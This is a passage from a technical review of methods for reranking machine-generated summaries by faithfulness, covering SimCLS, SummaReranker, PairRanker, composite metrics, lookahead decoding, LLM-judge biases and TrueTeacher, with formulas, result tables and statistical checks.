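For training, Liu and Liu sort the candidates from the highest ROUGE score, y₁, to the lowest, y_N. With r for the reference, the loss is

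L = Σᵢ max(0, s(x, yᵢ) − s(x, r)) + Σ_{i<j} max(0, s(x, yⱼ) − s(x, yᵢ) + (j − i)λ)

The first sum penalizes the model whenever a candidate outscores the reference. The second penalizes it when a better candidate doesn't outscore a worse one by a large enough margin, which is λ times the difference in their ranks. Liu and Liu set λ to 0.01, so the first candidate should score at least 0.03 higher than the fourth. If the model scores them 0.80 and 0.79, the penalty is 0.79 − 0.80 + 0.03 = 0.02.

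With 16 candidate summaries per article generated by BART, SimCLS raised ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail from 44.39 to 46.67. An oracle that picks the candidate with the highest ROUGE reached 54.36, so SimCLS closed about 23% of the gap between BART and the oracle. On XSum, which has one-sentence summaries, SimCLS closed less than 10% of the gap with four candidates per article from PEGASUS.

Encoding the source and the candidate summary separately seems to make faithfulness harder to judge. The model must compress the whole source without any information about the candidate's claims, and two summaries that differ only in a name or a "not" may have nearly the same encoding.

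SummaReranker avoids this by giving RoBERTa the source and one candidate as a single text. Every word of the candidate can then influence how the model reads the source, and the reverse. A small network turns the result into a probability p that this is the best candidate. The loss is binary cross-entropy,

L = −z log p − (1 − z) log(1 − p)

where z is 1 for the best candidate and 0 for any other. The model has a separate output for each metric it learns to predict, and in use it picks the candidate with the highest total probability.

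Ravaut and colleagues generated 60 candidates per article but trained on only two of them, the best and the worst. This sped up training and worked well, but the model learned from clear contrasts and not from near-ties. Reranking raised PEGASUS's ROUGE-1 score on CNN/DailyMail from 44.56 to 47.16.

Ravaut and colleagues also asked three graduate students whether the reranked summary or PEGASUS's top-ranked candidate was more faithful, using 50 articles from each of three datasets. On average, the students picked the reranked summary more often. That is encouraging for a reranker trained without faithfulness labels, but the sample is small.

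### PairRanker

Both of these designs are pointwise, meaning they score each candidate on its own. *LLM-BLENDER* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023) introduced PairRanker, which scores candidates in pairs. Its main purpose was to choose among answers from 11 language models, but Jiang and colleagues also tested it on summaries.

PairRanker reads the source text, candidate i, and candidate j, in that order, as one sequence with a marker before each text. The encoder, a DeBERTa model with about 400 million parameters, produces a vector for each marker. Because the encoder reads all three texts together, each candidate's vector also reflects the source and the other candidate. PairRanker joins the source's vector to each candidate's vector and passes each combination through a small network, which produces the scores sᵢ and sⱼ. The difference, c(i, j) = sᵢ − sⱼ, is the model's confidence that candidate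 i is better than candidate j.

The label for a pair comes from a metric Q, such as ROUGE, that compares each candidate with the reference. If candidate i has the higher value, its label zᵢ is 1 and zⱼ is 0. The loss that Jiang and colleagues print is

L = −zᵢ log σ(sᵢ) − zⱼ log σ(sⱼ)

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. This formula must be an abbreviation. It contains a term for the winner but none for the loser, so a model could minimize it by giving every candidate a high score. Jiang and colleagues write elsewhere that they used binary cross-entropy, which also penalizes a high score for the loser:

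L = −log σ(s_winner) − log(1 − σ(s_loser))

If the winner scores 1.2 and the loser 0.4, the loss is 0.26 + 0.91 = 1.17. If training moves the scores to 2.0 and −1.0, the loss falls to 0.13 + 0.31 = 0.44. When PairRanker learns several metrics, it has one output per metric and averages the losses.

Thirty candidates form 435 pairs, too many to train on for every article. Jiang and colleagues drew pairs at random, sometimes including the reference as a candidate, and found that five pairs per source were enough.

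The order of the two candidates can affect the answer because the encoder uses each word's position. To counter this, the researchers shuffled the order within every training pair, so that whether a candidate came first or second was unrelated to which one was better. The trained model chose the same candidate in both orders more than 90% of the time.

### Replacing ROUGE with faithfulness labels

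None of the three designs depends on ROUGE. Liu and Liu note that their ranking could come from any automatic metric or from human judgments. Faithfulness labels could therefore replace ROUGE, but they would change how much the model can learn from each source.

Suppose people have marked each candidate as faithful or unfaithful. In SimCLS, the second sum would cover only pairs with one candidate of each kind and use a fixed gap, because candidates with the same label have no correct order. The first sum would have to be dropped or limited to references that people had checked, since otherwise the model would learn to rank a reference with an error above a faithful candidate. SummaReranker would set z to 1 for every faithful candidate instead of only the best one. It would then be the same kind of classifier as FactCC, but trained on errors a generator had actually made.

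With binary faithfulness labels, PairRanker would be trained to rank the faithful candidate higher in pairs with one faithful and one unfaithful candidate, and pairs with equal labels would be dropped. If 80% of candidates are faithful and errors are independent, only 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of pairs are usable. Errors that recur across candidates reduce the share further. In Falke and colleagues' trial, only about half of the articles had both faithful and unfaithful candidates. Graded labels, such as the fraction of supported sentences, would make more pairs usable.

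### Turning comparisons into a winner

A pointwise scorer rates each of eight candidates once and picks the one with the highest score. A pairwise scorer compares candidates two at a time, so it needs a rule for combining the comparisons. Jiang and colleagues tested three such rules.

Two of the rules use every pair in both orders, which for eight candidates means 8 × 7 = 56 readings. MaxLogits adds up the margins by which a candidate wins or loses:

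total(i) = Σⱼ [c(i, j) − c(j, i)]

MaxWins counts the readings in which the model scored a candidate above the other one, regardless of the margin. Each candidate appears in 14 readings, seven times first and seven times second.

The third rule is a single pass, like one round of bubble sort. The system shuffles the candidates and compares the first two. It then compares the winner with the third candidate, the winner of that comparison with the fourth, and so on. Eight candidates need seven comparisons, or 14 readings if the model reads each pair in both orders.

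The three rules can disagree. In the following invented example, A, B and C are strong candidates, and D to H are weak ones that lose to all three in both orders and differ little from each other. Between A and B, the model favours A by 0.9 when A comes first and B by 0.3 when B comes first. The combined margin is 0.6 in A's favour, but each candidate wins once. All other pairs in the table have the same winner in both orders.

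| Candidate | Margin over A | Margin over B | Margin over C | Margin over each of D–H | MaxLogits total | Readings won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | +0.6 | −0.4 | +1.0 | 5.2 | 11 |
| B | −0.6 | – | +1.0 | +1.5 | 7.9 | 13 |
| C | +0.4 | −1.0 | – | +2.0 | 9.4 | 12 |

MaxLogits picks C, mostly because C beats the weak candidates by wide margins, although B beats C in a direct comparison. MaxWins picks B. The single pass's pick depends on the shuffled order, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Whichever of the three comes last wins, since it beats the winner of the other two. A pointwise scorer can't produce such a cycle, because it puts all candidates on one scale.

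Cycles may be rare in practice. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) looked for them in the verdicts of four large-model judges, which are large language models prompted to rate or compare texts. The judges compared summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. Among sets of three summaries where a judge chose the same winner of every pair regardless of which summary came first, at most 1.7% formed a cycle. But only 117 to 365 of the 800 sets met that condition, depending on the judge.

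### Results on news summaries and GPT-3 outputs

In the appendix to *LLM-BLENDER*, Jiang and colleagues rerank candidate summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, generated by two models. One was PEGASUS, which had been trained on the dataset and produced 30 candidates per article. The other was text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. The rerankers had not been trained on any GPT-3 outputs. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores.

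| Selection method | PEGASUS | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| No reranking | 44.56 | 37.96 |
| SummaReranker | 47.16 | 39.62 |
| PairRanker, single pass | 47.29 | 40.41 |
| PairRanker, MaxWins | 47.29 | 40.37 |
| PairRanker, MaxLogits | 47.39 | 40.48 |
| Oracle | – | 45.46 |

PairRanker beat SummaReranker by 0.23 points on PEGASUS's summaries and 0.86 on GPT-3's. On the GPT-3 summaries it closed about a third of the gap to the oracle, compared with 22% for SummaReranker. This is good evidence that a small reranker can transfer to a generator it was not trained on, but weaker evidence for scoring candidates in pairs, because PairRanker uses DeBERTa and SummaReranker's 47.16 comes from the original RoBERTa version. On Falke and colleagues' sentence pairs, changing the encoder had made a ten-point difference.

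The choice of rule hardly affected the results. MaxLogits gained only 0.1 points more than the single pass, although it needs 870 readings for 30 candidates and the single pass needs 58.

ROUGE measures similarity to the reference summaries, which PEGASUS had learned to imitate and GPT-3 had not, so GPT-3's low scores don't show that its summaries were worse. Zarei and colleagues cite two studies of news datasets in which summaries by large language models often did better than the references. Similarity to a reference is therefore a doubtful target for current generators, even when the goal is general quality. Jiang and colleagues did not measure faithfulness, so the table gives no evidence about it.

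### The case for pairs, and its limits

Jiang and colleagues argue that good generators often produce candidates so similar that even people struggle to rate them without comparing them directly. Their results on shorter texts fit this explanation. In Chinese–English translation, where candidates may differ by only a few words, SummaReranker raised the standard quality score by 0.6% and PairRanker by 6.1%. When the task was to write a sentence from a few given concepts, SummaReranker made the results slightly worse and PairRanker slightly improved them.

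The argument should also apply to faithfulness, since one wrong name or missing qualifier can make a summary unfaithful. ChatGPT noticed that the words "half of" were missing from the Radio Rentals summary only when it also saw the correct version. But close pairs are hard for a pairwise scorer too. When two candidates were ranked close together, PairRanker was less accurate and more often changed its answer when their order was swapped.

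Order has a much larger effect on judges not trained against it. In Zarei and colleagues' study, each judge read 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders and had to pick a winner every time. In 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt, the judge picked the same position both times, and therefore a different summary each time. Most judges favoured the summary next to the article. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in 52% of pairs and whichever came second in 1%. When the article came last, the model favoured the second summary.

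Reading every pair in both orders exposes such contradictions but doubles the number of readings. In *LLM Optimization Unlocks Real-Time Pairwise Reranking*, Wu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) read each pair only once at the bank Capital One, where a language model compares documents that a search engine has found. They always put the document with the lower search ranking first, to offset the model's expected bias toward whatever it reads first. The correct document came out on top exactly as often as with two readings. A summary reranker could order its pairs the same way, using the generator's own ranking, which would reduce the single pass over eight candidates to seven readings. A developer would first have to measure which position the scorer favors, because this varied so much in Zarei and colleagues' study.

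A second candidate also leaves less room for the source. SummaReranker accepts at most 512 tokens, and CNN/DailyMail articles average 767 words, so it already cuts off the end of many articles. With 100-token summaries, a pointwise scorer with this limit has about 410 tokens left for the source and a pairwise scorer has about 310. With 200-token summaries, they have about 310 and 110. Truncation matters more for faithfulness than for ROUGE, because a claim looks unsupported if its evidence was cut off. Splitting the source into chunks is also harder with pairs, because the evidence for the two candidates may be in different chunks.

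Judges that compare two texts side by side can also be swayed by tone and length. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took pairs of chatbot answers, found which one a judge preferred, and rewrote the other to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judges, four open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, then reversed their preference in about 35% of cases when they compared the answers directly, but in only 9% when they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7.

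A second test used pairs of answers that both followed all of the user's formatting instructions, so the judges should have rated them equal. When the judges scored the answers separately, they gave both the same score in 85–93% of pairs, but when they compared the answers directly, they declared a tie in only 2–7%. If two candidates are equally faithful, a pairwise scorer of this kind would choose between them on style. That choice wouldn't reduce faithfulness, but style could also outweigh a small error, such as when an unfaithful summary sounds more confident than a faithful one.

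### Evidence on faithfulness itself

Most comparisons of pointwise and pairwise scoring concern general quality. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), for example, prompts its pointwise judge for a single number covering helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness. *SCAN* (2025), a method for evaluating language models, cites earlier findings, also about general quality, that pairwise judging is typically more reliable.

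Faithfulness may be different because it doesn't depend on the other candidates. *MDSEval* (2025), a benchmark for summaries of conversations that include images, uses pairwise comparison for every quality except faithfulness, on the grounds that faithfulness needs an independent judgment. In practice, a pairwise scorer also picks a winner when both candidates are unfaithful, and its margin doesn't reveal that neither is fit to show. A pointwise score can at least trigger a warning when it falls below a threshold.

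Zarei and colleagues provide indirect evidence that the order of the summaries affects judgments of faithfulness less than judgments of some other qualities. In one version of their test, the judges wrote an analysis of each summary before comparing them and could call the two equal. Judges' answers changed with the order at a median rate of 15.3% for consistency, the criterion closest to faithfulness, and 42.7% for informativeness. However, a judge that calls two summaries equal in both orders also counts as stable. The study has no human labels, so it can't show whether the stable answers were right.

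*MAMM-REFINE* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares each method's choices with human faithfulness labels. The study used summaries of interviews (MediaSum) and city council meetings (MeetingBank), selecting sources where people had judged only one of the available summaries to be faithful. Each test set mixes that summary with unfaithful ones. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet read all the candidates together and picked the most faithful. In some runs, two models saw each other's answers and could change their own, for up to ten rounds. MiniCheck, a small classifier, scored each candidate separately. The table shows how often each method picked the faithful summary.

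| Method | MediaSum, 2 | MediaSum, 3 | MeetingBank, 2 | MeetingBank, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 56.7% | 46.7% | 80.0% | 53.3% |
| GPT-4o | 73.1% | 38.5% | 62.5% | 65.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.6% | 50.0% | 78.1% | 56.3% |
| Two Claude models | 92.3% | 46.2% | 81.3% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 92.3% | 53.8% | 81.3% | 68.8% |

Wan and colleagues treat the column numbers as the total number of candidates when they discuss these results, but as the number of unfaithful summaries when they describe the test. Under the second reading, every set has one more candidate, so random choice in the columns headed 2 would be right 33% of the time, not 50%.

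Models that read the candidates side by side achieved the best result, 92.3% on MediaSum, which Wan and colleagues connect with earlier findings that language models do well at pairwise comparison. These models lost their advantage as the sets grew. In the largest sets, labeled 4, MiniCheck beat the combination of GPT-4o and Claude 53.3% to 45.5% on MediaSum and 76.7% to 62.5% on MeetingBank.

There also appear to be very few test sets, 13 for MediaSum and 16 for MeetingBank. Most of the large models' percentages match whole or half numbers out of those totals, so one set changes a score by about 8 percentage points on MediaSum and 6 on MeetingBank. MiniCheck's percentages fit neither total but match whole numbers out of 30, which suggests that it was tested on a different group of sets.

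Model size also complicates the comparison, since MiniCheck is small and the other models are large commercial systems. A second test in the same study helps to separate the effect of size from that of format, because every model judged summary sentences one at a time as faithful or unfaithful. On MediaSum, MiniCheck's balanced accuracy was 72.8%, close to GPT-4o's 72.1% and Claude's 72.7%. The large models' lead in choosing between summaries on MediaSum may therefore come from reading them together. On MeetingBank, by contrast, the large models were clearly better on single sentences, at 76.5% and 77.7% against MiniCheck's 69.8%, but neither did better than MiniCheck at picking the faithful summary in the smallest sets. A fair test of the format would need one model to judge the same candidates both singly and together.

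## 2023: reranking by faithfulness tested with human readers

SimCLS, SummaReranker and PairRanker learned to predict how closely a summary would resemble a reference, so their gains in ROUGE did not prove that their summaries were more faithful. In their 2023 study of beam search and sampling, Wan and colleagues selected summaries for faithfulness directly, then had people rate them. BART-large generated ten candidates per article by beam search, and a scorer selected one using metrics designed to check generated text against its source, rather than general entailment models like those Falke and colleagues had tried.

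### One score from four metrics

The scorer combines FactCC, DAE, QuestEval and BS-Fact. DAE here gives the share of summary sentences with at least one unsupported grammatical link, so a lower value is better. QuestEval compares answers to questions, much as QAGS does. BS-Fact matches each word of the summary to the most similar word in the source, using an encoder's vectors, and averages the similarities. With every metric written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the composite score is

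s(x, y) = 0.29 × FactCC − 0.29 × DAE + 1.97 × BS-Fact + 0.94 × QuestEval − 1.91

Wan and colleagues found the weights by linear regression on human judgments of news summaries. The constant at the end is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect which summary is chosen.

They used a composite metric because reranking by a single metric mostly improves the score on that metric. The table shows average scores on XSum when different metrics are used to select from the same ten candidates.

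| Who chooses | BS-Fact | FactCC | DAE (errors) | QuestEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 89.5 | 23.0 | 63.5 | 37.1 |
| BS-Fact | 90.2 | 22.1 | 56.3 | 38.0 |
| FactCC | 89.4 | 41.9 | 63.5 | 37.0 |
| DAE | 89.5 | 23.3 | 50.8 | 37.3 |
| QuestEval | 89.6 | 23.1 | 60.4 | 41.2 |
| Composite | 89.8 | 40.1 | 51.5 | 40.1 |

Choosing summaries by FactCC raises the FactCC score by 19 points but barely changes the other three metrics. Choosing by BS-Fact lowers the FactCC score slightly, and on CNN/DailyMail choosing by QuestEval lowers it from 84.2 to 82.8. If all four metrics measured faithfulness well, a gain on one should bring clear gains on the others. The composite comes close to the best scores on FactCC, DAE and QuestEval, but that alone doesn't show that the summaries are more faithful.

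A metric with a large weight can also have little effect on which summary is chosen. BS-Fact has the largest weight, but its values hardly differ between candidates. On XSum, choosing summaries by the composite score raises that score by about 0.12. FactCC contributes about 0.050 of this, DAE 0.035, QuestEval 0.029 and BS-Fact only 0.007, calculated by multiplying each metric's change by its weight.

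Combining the metrics helped more than fitting their weights. On FRANK, a collection of summaries with human error labels, the correlation with human judgments was 0.30 for the best single metric, 0.34 for a plain average of the metrics and 0.37 for the composite with fitted weights. For XSum summaries alone, the fitted composite had a lower rank correlation than the plain average, 0.19 compared with 0.32.

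Later work further supports learned weights, though in other settings. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) used 33 scoring models to select among answers by Llama 3.3 70B. Weights learned from labelled answers raised the success rate by an average of 7.8% over an unweighted mean. In *Faithfulness metric fusion*, Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) replaced linear regression with a tree-based model and got closer agreement with human ratings in every domain they tested. But most of their metrics need a reference answer or summary, which a reranker doesn't have for a new document.

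### Better candidates in a wider beam

Widening the beam improved the best candidate much more than the first-ranked one. Greedy search, which yields a single candidate, had a DAE error rate of 65.4% on XSum. With ten candidates, the error rate fell to 63.5% for the first-ranked summary and 50.8% for the best available. The QuestEval score rose from 36.5 to 37.1 for the first-ranked summary and to 41.2 for the best available.

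Some of this growth comes from noise, because the highest of ten noisy scores tends to exceed a single noisy score even when all ten summaries are equally faithful. Human ratings are needed to distinguish better summaries from those that scored high by chance.

Reranking with the composite improved automatic faithfulness scores on both news datasets. On CNN/DailyMail, it cut the DAE error rate from 3.3% to 1.9% and raised FactCC from 84.2 to 90.3. It also improved all four metrics on WikiHow, a collection of how-to articles that was not used to fit the weights. But ROUGE-L fell from 37.1 to 36.4 on XSum. Wan and colleagues attribute such losses partly to the reference summaries, since more than 70% of XSum's references contain unsupported material.

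### What the readers found

For each dataset, crowd workers who had passed a test by explaining the factual errors in three summaries rated summaries of 200 articles. Three workers rated each summary, and the majority decided. An error was major if a newspaper would have to print a correction for it, such as putting a fire in Seattle when the article says Portland. A misspelled name counted as minor.

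Crowd workers also judged informativeness. They saw the summaries from five systems together and picked the most and the least informative. A system's score is the percentage of times they picked it as best minus the percentage of times they picked it as worst.

| Method | XSum: no error | XSum: major error | XSum: informativeness | CNN/DailyMail: no error | CNN/DailyMail: informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
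| Greedy search | 45.0% | 43.0% | 3.0 | 92.5% | −8.2 |
| Beam search | 43.5% | 44.5% | 1.8 | 98.0% | 8.5 |
| Beam search, reranked | 49.5% | 36.5% | 1.0 | 98.5% | −2.8 |
| Beam search with lookahead | 56.5% | 31.5% | 17.7 | 98.5% | 31.0 |

On XSum, reranking raised the share of summaries without errors by six points and cut major errors by eight points, but half of the selected summaries still contained an error. On CNN/DailyMail there were almost no errors to correct, and the half-point gain amounts to one article. The 98% error-free rate there is probably too high, because workers rated only one sentence of each summary. If a summary has three sentences and each is independently correct 98% of the time, about 94% of summaries would be free of errors.

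On CNN/DailyMail, reranking produced no measurable gain in faithfulness and lowered the summaries' informativeness score by 11.3 points. If workers had picked at random, the standard error of a difference between two systems would be about 4 points with 600 independent votes, or about 7 if the three votes on each article always agreed. The true figure is somewhere between, so the loss of informativeness may be real but isn't certain. A loss is plausible because three of the scorer's four metrics check only whether the source supports the summary. Only QuestEval also checks whether the summary answers questions about the source's important content.

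### How certain is a gain of six points?

Wan and colleagues give no significance test for the human ratings, but the percentages are enough for a rough one. The standard error of a percentage p from n items is √(p(1 − p)/n), the formula that *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) applies to benchmark scores. With 200 summaries, it is 3.5 points for both 43.5% and 49.5%. If the two samples were independent, the 6-point gain would have a standard error of √(3.5² + 3.5²), or 5.0 points, and a 95% interval from about −4 to +16.

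This is too pessimistic, since both methods summarized the same 200 articles. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing two systems item by item in such cases, which removes the variation caused by some articles being harder than others. Suppose reranking corrected b summaries and spoiled c. The standard error of the gain is then

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

A six-point gain means that reranking corrected 12 more summaries than it spoiled, but the published totals don't include either count. In Falke and colleagues' trial, BERT corrected 25 choices and spoiled 10. At the same ratio, Wan and colleagues' reranker would have corrected 20 and spoiled 8, for a gain of 6 ± 5 points (two standard errors). If it had corrected 30 and spoiled 18, the gain would be 6 ± 7 points, and chance could explain it. The gain exceeds two standard errors only if reranking changed the verdict on 36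 articles or fewer.

The reranker probably helped on XSum, but the size of the benefit is uncertain, as is often the case in small human studies. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) found that the most typical design for human ratings is too small to detect small differences between models. A study using separate articles for each method would need about 1,080 articles per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 43.5% to 49.5%. Using the same articles for both methods would reduce that number.

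### Steering the generator while it writes

The best human ratings went to lookahead, which applies a faithfulness metric before the summary is finished. At each step the system takes the five most probable next tokens and completes a full summary from each by greedy search. It then ranks the tokens by

log P(y₁ … yₜ | x) + w × h(y₁ … y_end, x)

where P is the generator's probability for the text so far, h is the BS-Fact score of the completed summary, and w is a weight (25 for CNN/DailyMail and 55 for XSum). In one example, "World" is the most probable next word but leads to an unsupported claim, so the system writes "British" instead. Completing the summary matters. When Wan and colleagues scored only the words written so far, greedy search on XSum improved its DAE error rate by 1.3 points, compared with 4.9 for full lookahead.

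Lookahead can reach summaries that an ordinary beam would have discarded, so it is not limited to the ten finished candidates that a reranker chooses from. On XSum it raised the share of error-free summaries by 13 points over beam search, which is well outside the margin of error even if the samples are treated as independent. Its 7-point lead over reranking is less certain, for the same reason that reranking's own gain is. Readers also rated its summaries more informative than those of any other method on both datasets. However, lookahead is much slower and needs access to the generator's probabilities, whereas a reranker can work with only the finished texts.

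### Does the reranker just prefer copying?

Copied sentences are rarely unfaithful, so a scorer could raise faithfulness simply by choosing the candidates that copy most. Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, measured how strongly the two are linked. Their measure of abstractiveness, MINT, is

MINT = 1 − H(p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄, lcsr)

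Here p₁ to p₄ are the shares of the summary's one- to four-word sequences that also occur in the source. The last term, lcsr, is the length of the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, divided by the summary's length. H is the harmonic mean. A summary copied word for word scores 0.

Dreyer and colleagues then made a BART model reword more by penalizing long copied phrases. As its score on MINT, a measure of rewording, rose from 17.6% to 70.8% on CNN/DailyMail, the share of its summaries that annotators rated factual fell from 91.2% to 76.7%. In one example, a heavily reworded summary reported a panda cub's online debut as its birth.

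Wan and colleagues checked for this effect on the 200 XSum articles. Their more faithful methods did copy more, but they report that the gains in faithfulness were considerably larger than the losses in abstractiveness. They give figures only for lookahead, which was 29.9% more faithful than beam search and 7.3% less abstractive, both in relative terms. These percentages are on different scales, so they don't show how much of the gain came from copying, but Dreyer and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate. A relative fall of 7.3% is at most 7.3 points of MINT. For a model trained on Multi-News, a collection of summaries of several articles, each extra point of MINT lowered factuality by as much as 0.85 points. At that rate, copying would explain at most about 6 points of lookahead's 13-point gain. There is more doubt about reranking's gain, which was smaller.

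Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, addressed the objection more directly. They trained four BART models on examples with different amounts of copying, which showed how faithful a system becomes through copying alone. Two earlier methods for improving faithfulness did not consistently beat this control. They then built a selector that took one candidate from each of the four models. A FactCC model, fine-tuned on human ratings, discarded the candidates it classified as unfaithful, and the selector chose the most abstractive of the rest.

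On Gigaword, where the task is to write a headline from an article's first sentence, an ordinary BART model copied 76.1% of its words, and readers rated its headlines faithful 83.3% of the time. The selector copied 64.6% and reached 84.2%. Interpolating between the control models gives about 82% at that level of copying, so the selector scored roughly two points higher than its copying would predict. With a stricter threshold it reached 88.0%, but it then copied 79.9% of its words and did no better than the control at that level of copying. A reranker can therefore favour rewording without losing faithfulness if its designers build in that preference and choose the threshold carefully.

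Newer checkers still have this problem. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested five, including GPT-4 Turbo, and found that all of them tended to reject supported claims that were heavily reworded. When an unsupported claim in a summary shared most of its wording with the source, the checkers caught it only about half the time.

### When similar metrics choose and grade

A second weakness of the automatic results is that Wan and colleagues graded the reranked summaries with the same four metrics that had selected them. On XSum, the average of the four, with DAE reversed so that higher is better, is 46.5 for beam search, 50.8 for lookahead and 54.6 for reranking, but the human readers ranked lookahead first. Most of reranking's lead in the average comes from the FactCC score, which reranking raised by 17 points and lookahead by less than one.

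Grading with a different metric is the usual remedy, but it may not be enough, because metrics with similar designs and training data can miss the same errors. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) tested it on translation in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They drew 128 translations of each text from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, used various metrics to choose one, and had people mark the errors. The translations chosen by MetricX-QE, which uses only the source and the candidate, scored higher than those from greedy search on six other neural metrics, but human raters found them worse. In one case, two metrics chose a fluent translation saying that an item was out of stock, when the Chinese source said that the seller had not yet shipped it.

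Kovacs and colleagues also combined metrics into ensembles. They ranked the 128 candidates by each metric and chose the one with the best average rank, so the metrics' different scales did not matter. Human raters judged the best ensemble significantly better than greedy search, while choosing by a single metric generally brought no improvement. The finding supports Wan and colleagues' decision to combine metrics, although translation metrics also reward fluency and the size of the effect may differ for summaries.

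A composite scorer is limited by the metrics it combines. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) tested several metrics on unfaithful summaries and on versions that people had corrected. Scores from QuestEval, which has a sizeable weight in Wan and colleagues' scorer, did not meaningfully improve after the corrections. Appending sentences with no real content raised the scores from most of the other metrics. Godbole and Jia advise researchers not to rely on automatic scores alone when claiming to have reduced errors.

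### Training the generator to rank

Dixit, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Improving Factuality of Abstractive Summarization without Sacrificing Summary Quality*, used FactCC and ROUGE to rank candidate summaries during training rather than at inference. They generated 32 candidates for each XSum article, half of them from a model already trained to be more faithful. They used FactCC to divide the candidates into faithful and unfaithful groups, then kept the faithful summaries with the highest ROUGE scores and the unfaithful ones with the lowest. With a ranking loss like that of SimCLS, they trained the generator to give the faithful summaries a higher probability. The resulting system, EFactSum, writes a single summary and needs no separate scorer.

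Including ROUGE preserved the general quality of the summaries. Without it, the FactCC score on XSum was nearly the same, but ROUGE-L fell from 39.5 to 38.3. BRIO, an earlier method trained to rank candidates by ROUGE alone, raised ROUGE-L on CNN/DailyMail from 39.4 to 44.0 but lowered FactCC from 49.1 to 30.4.

EFactSum's gains did not come from copying, since its summaries took slightly fewer words from the source than the original generator's did. But the gains may partly reflect training on FactCC, which was also used to evaluate the summaries. On XSum, EFactSum's FactCC score rose from 24.3 to 30.5, a relative gain of 25%, while its error rate on DAE, which was not used in training, fell by only about 2%. On CNN/DailyMail, the DAE error rate fell by 16%. Dixit and colleagues take the DAE improvement as evidence that the training did not exploit quirks of FactCC, but they did not test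 this with human raters.

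## 2023–2026: small classifiers that check summaries by large models

Most of the summaries in the trials up to 2023 came from models such as BART and PEGASUS. Scorers built for these summaries were much less accurate on those written by large language models. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested a range of checkers on summaries with human labels. AlignScore had a balanced accuracy of 72.7% on news summaries by BART, PEGASUS and T5, but 52.8%, close to guessing, on RAGTruth, which has news summaries by models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. GPT-4o, prompted as a judge, did better on the newer summaries, scoring 85.1% on RAGTruth and 80.4% on the older set.

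The best generators made fewer errors than before. *Light-Weight Hallucination Detection using Contrastive Learning for Conditional Text Generation* (Yamada and Arase, 2025) used RAGTruth articles that six models had each summarized. In its test set, 85 of Mistral-7B's summaries contained unsupported material, compared with 5 of GPT-4's. When unfaithful summaries are rare, a scorer can keep the same balanced accuracy even though most of the summaries it flags are faithful. For example, if 4 of 100 summaries are unfaithful and the scorer judges 75% of each kind correctly, it flags 3 unfaithful summaries and 24 faithful ones.

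The remaining errors could also be subtle. *MiniCheck* gives an example from a broadcast discussion about airlines. One speaker said that airlines blame the weather and labour problems, and call both beyond their control. Another accepted the excuse about the weather but not the one about labour. According to the summary, airlines consider both beyond their control, "but experts disagree". This is wrong about the weather, and to detect the error a scorer has to split the sentence into separate facts and combine what the two speakers said.

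The artificial training errors of 2019–2022 looked quite different. *TrueTeacher* (Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues, 2023) took a CNN article about crews rescuing a fire engine from a waterlogged sinkhole and applied four earlier methods for making unfaithful summaries. FactCC's rules produced doubled words such as "waterwater", which a strong generator is unlikely to write. Falsesum's version had the truck "nearly swallowed by water", which is hardly an error, since the sinkhole was full of water.

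### From an article to a label

Gekhman and colleagues' method, TrueTeacher, takes its errors from summaries written by models. The researchers fine-tuned five versions of T5 on XSum, the largest with 11 billion parameters, and had each one summarize articles from CNN/DailyMail. For the fire-engine article, one model wrote "A firefighter has rescued a truck that sank in Los Angeles, causing extensive flooding." The sentence sounds natural but contains two errors, since whole crews worked on the rescue and the flooding came before the accident.

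The researchers then gave the article and the summary to FLAN-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and asked whether the two were consistent. Its answer, "inconsistent", became the label. The article, summary and label make one training example, which no person had to write or check.

Repeating this produced about 1.4 million examples. Weak generators supplied many of the errors. FLAN-PaLM labeled 68% of the summaries by the smallest T5 model unfaithful, but only 14% of those by the largest.

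The scorer is another T5 model with 11 billion parameters, trained on these examples and on Adversarial NLI. It needs only the source and the summary, unlike classifiers that use the generator's attention weights. On five older sets of labelled summaries, its area under the ROC curve averaged 0.878, compared with 0.827 for the same model trained on Adversarial NLI alone and 0.849 for FLAN-PaLM. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the student scored higher than FLAN-PaLM, its much larger teacher, because it had specialized in one task and one kind of text.

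When specialists checked 100 of FLAN-PaLM's labels, they found that 49 of the 50 "inconsistent" labels were right, but only 40 of the 50 "consistent" ones were. A scorer trained on such labels may learn to accept some unfaithful summaries, which is the mistake that most limits reranking. Filtering out doubtful labels made the remaining ones more accurate but, surprisingly, didn't improve the student model trained on them.

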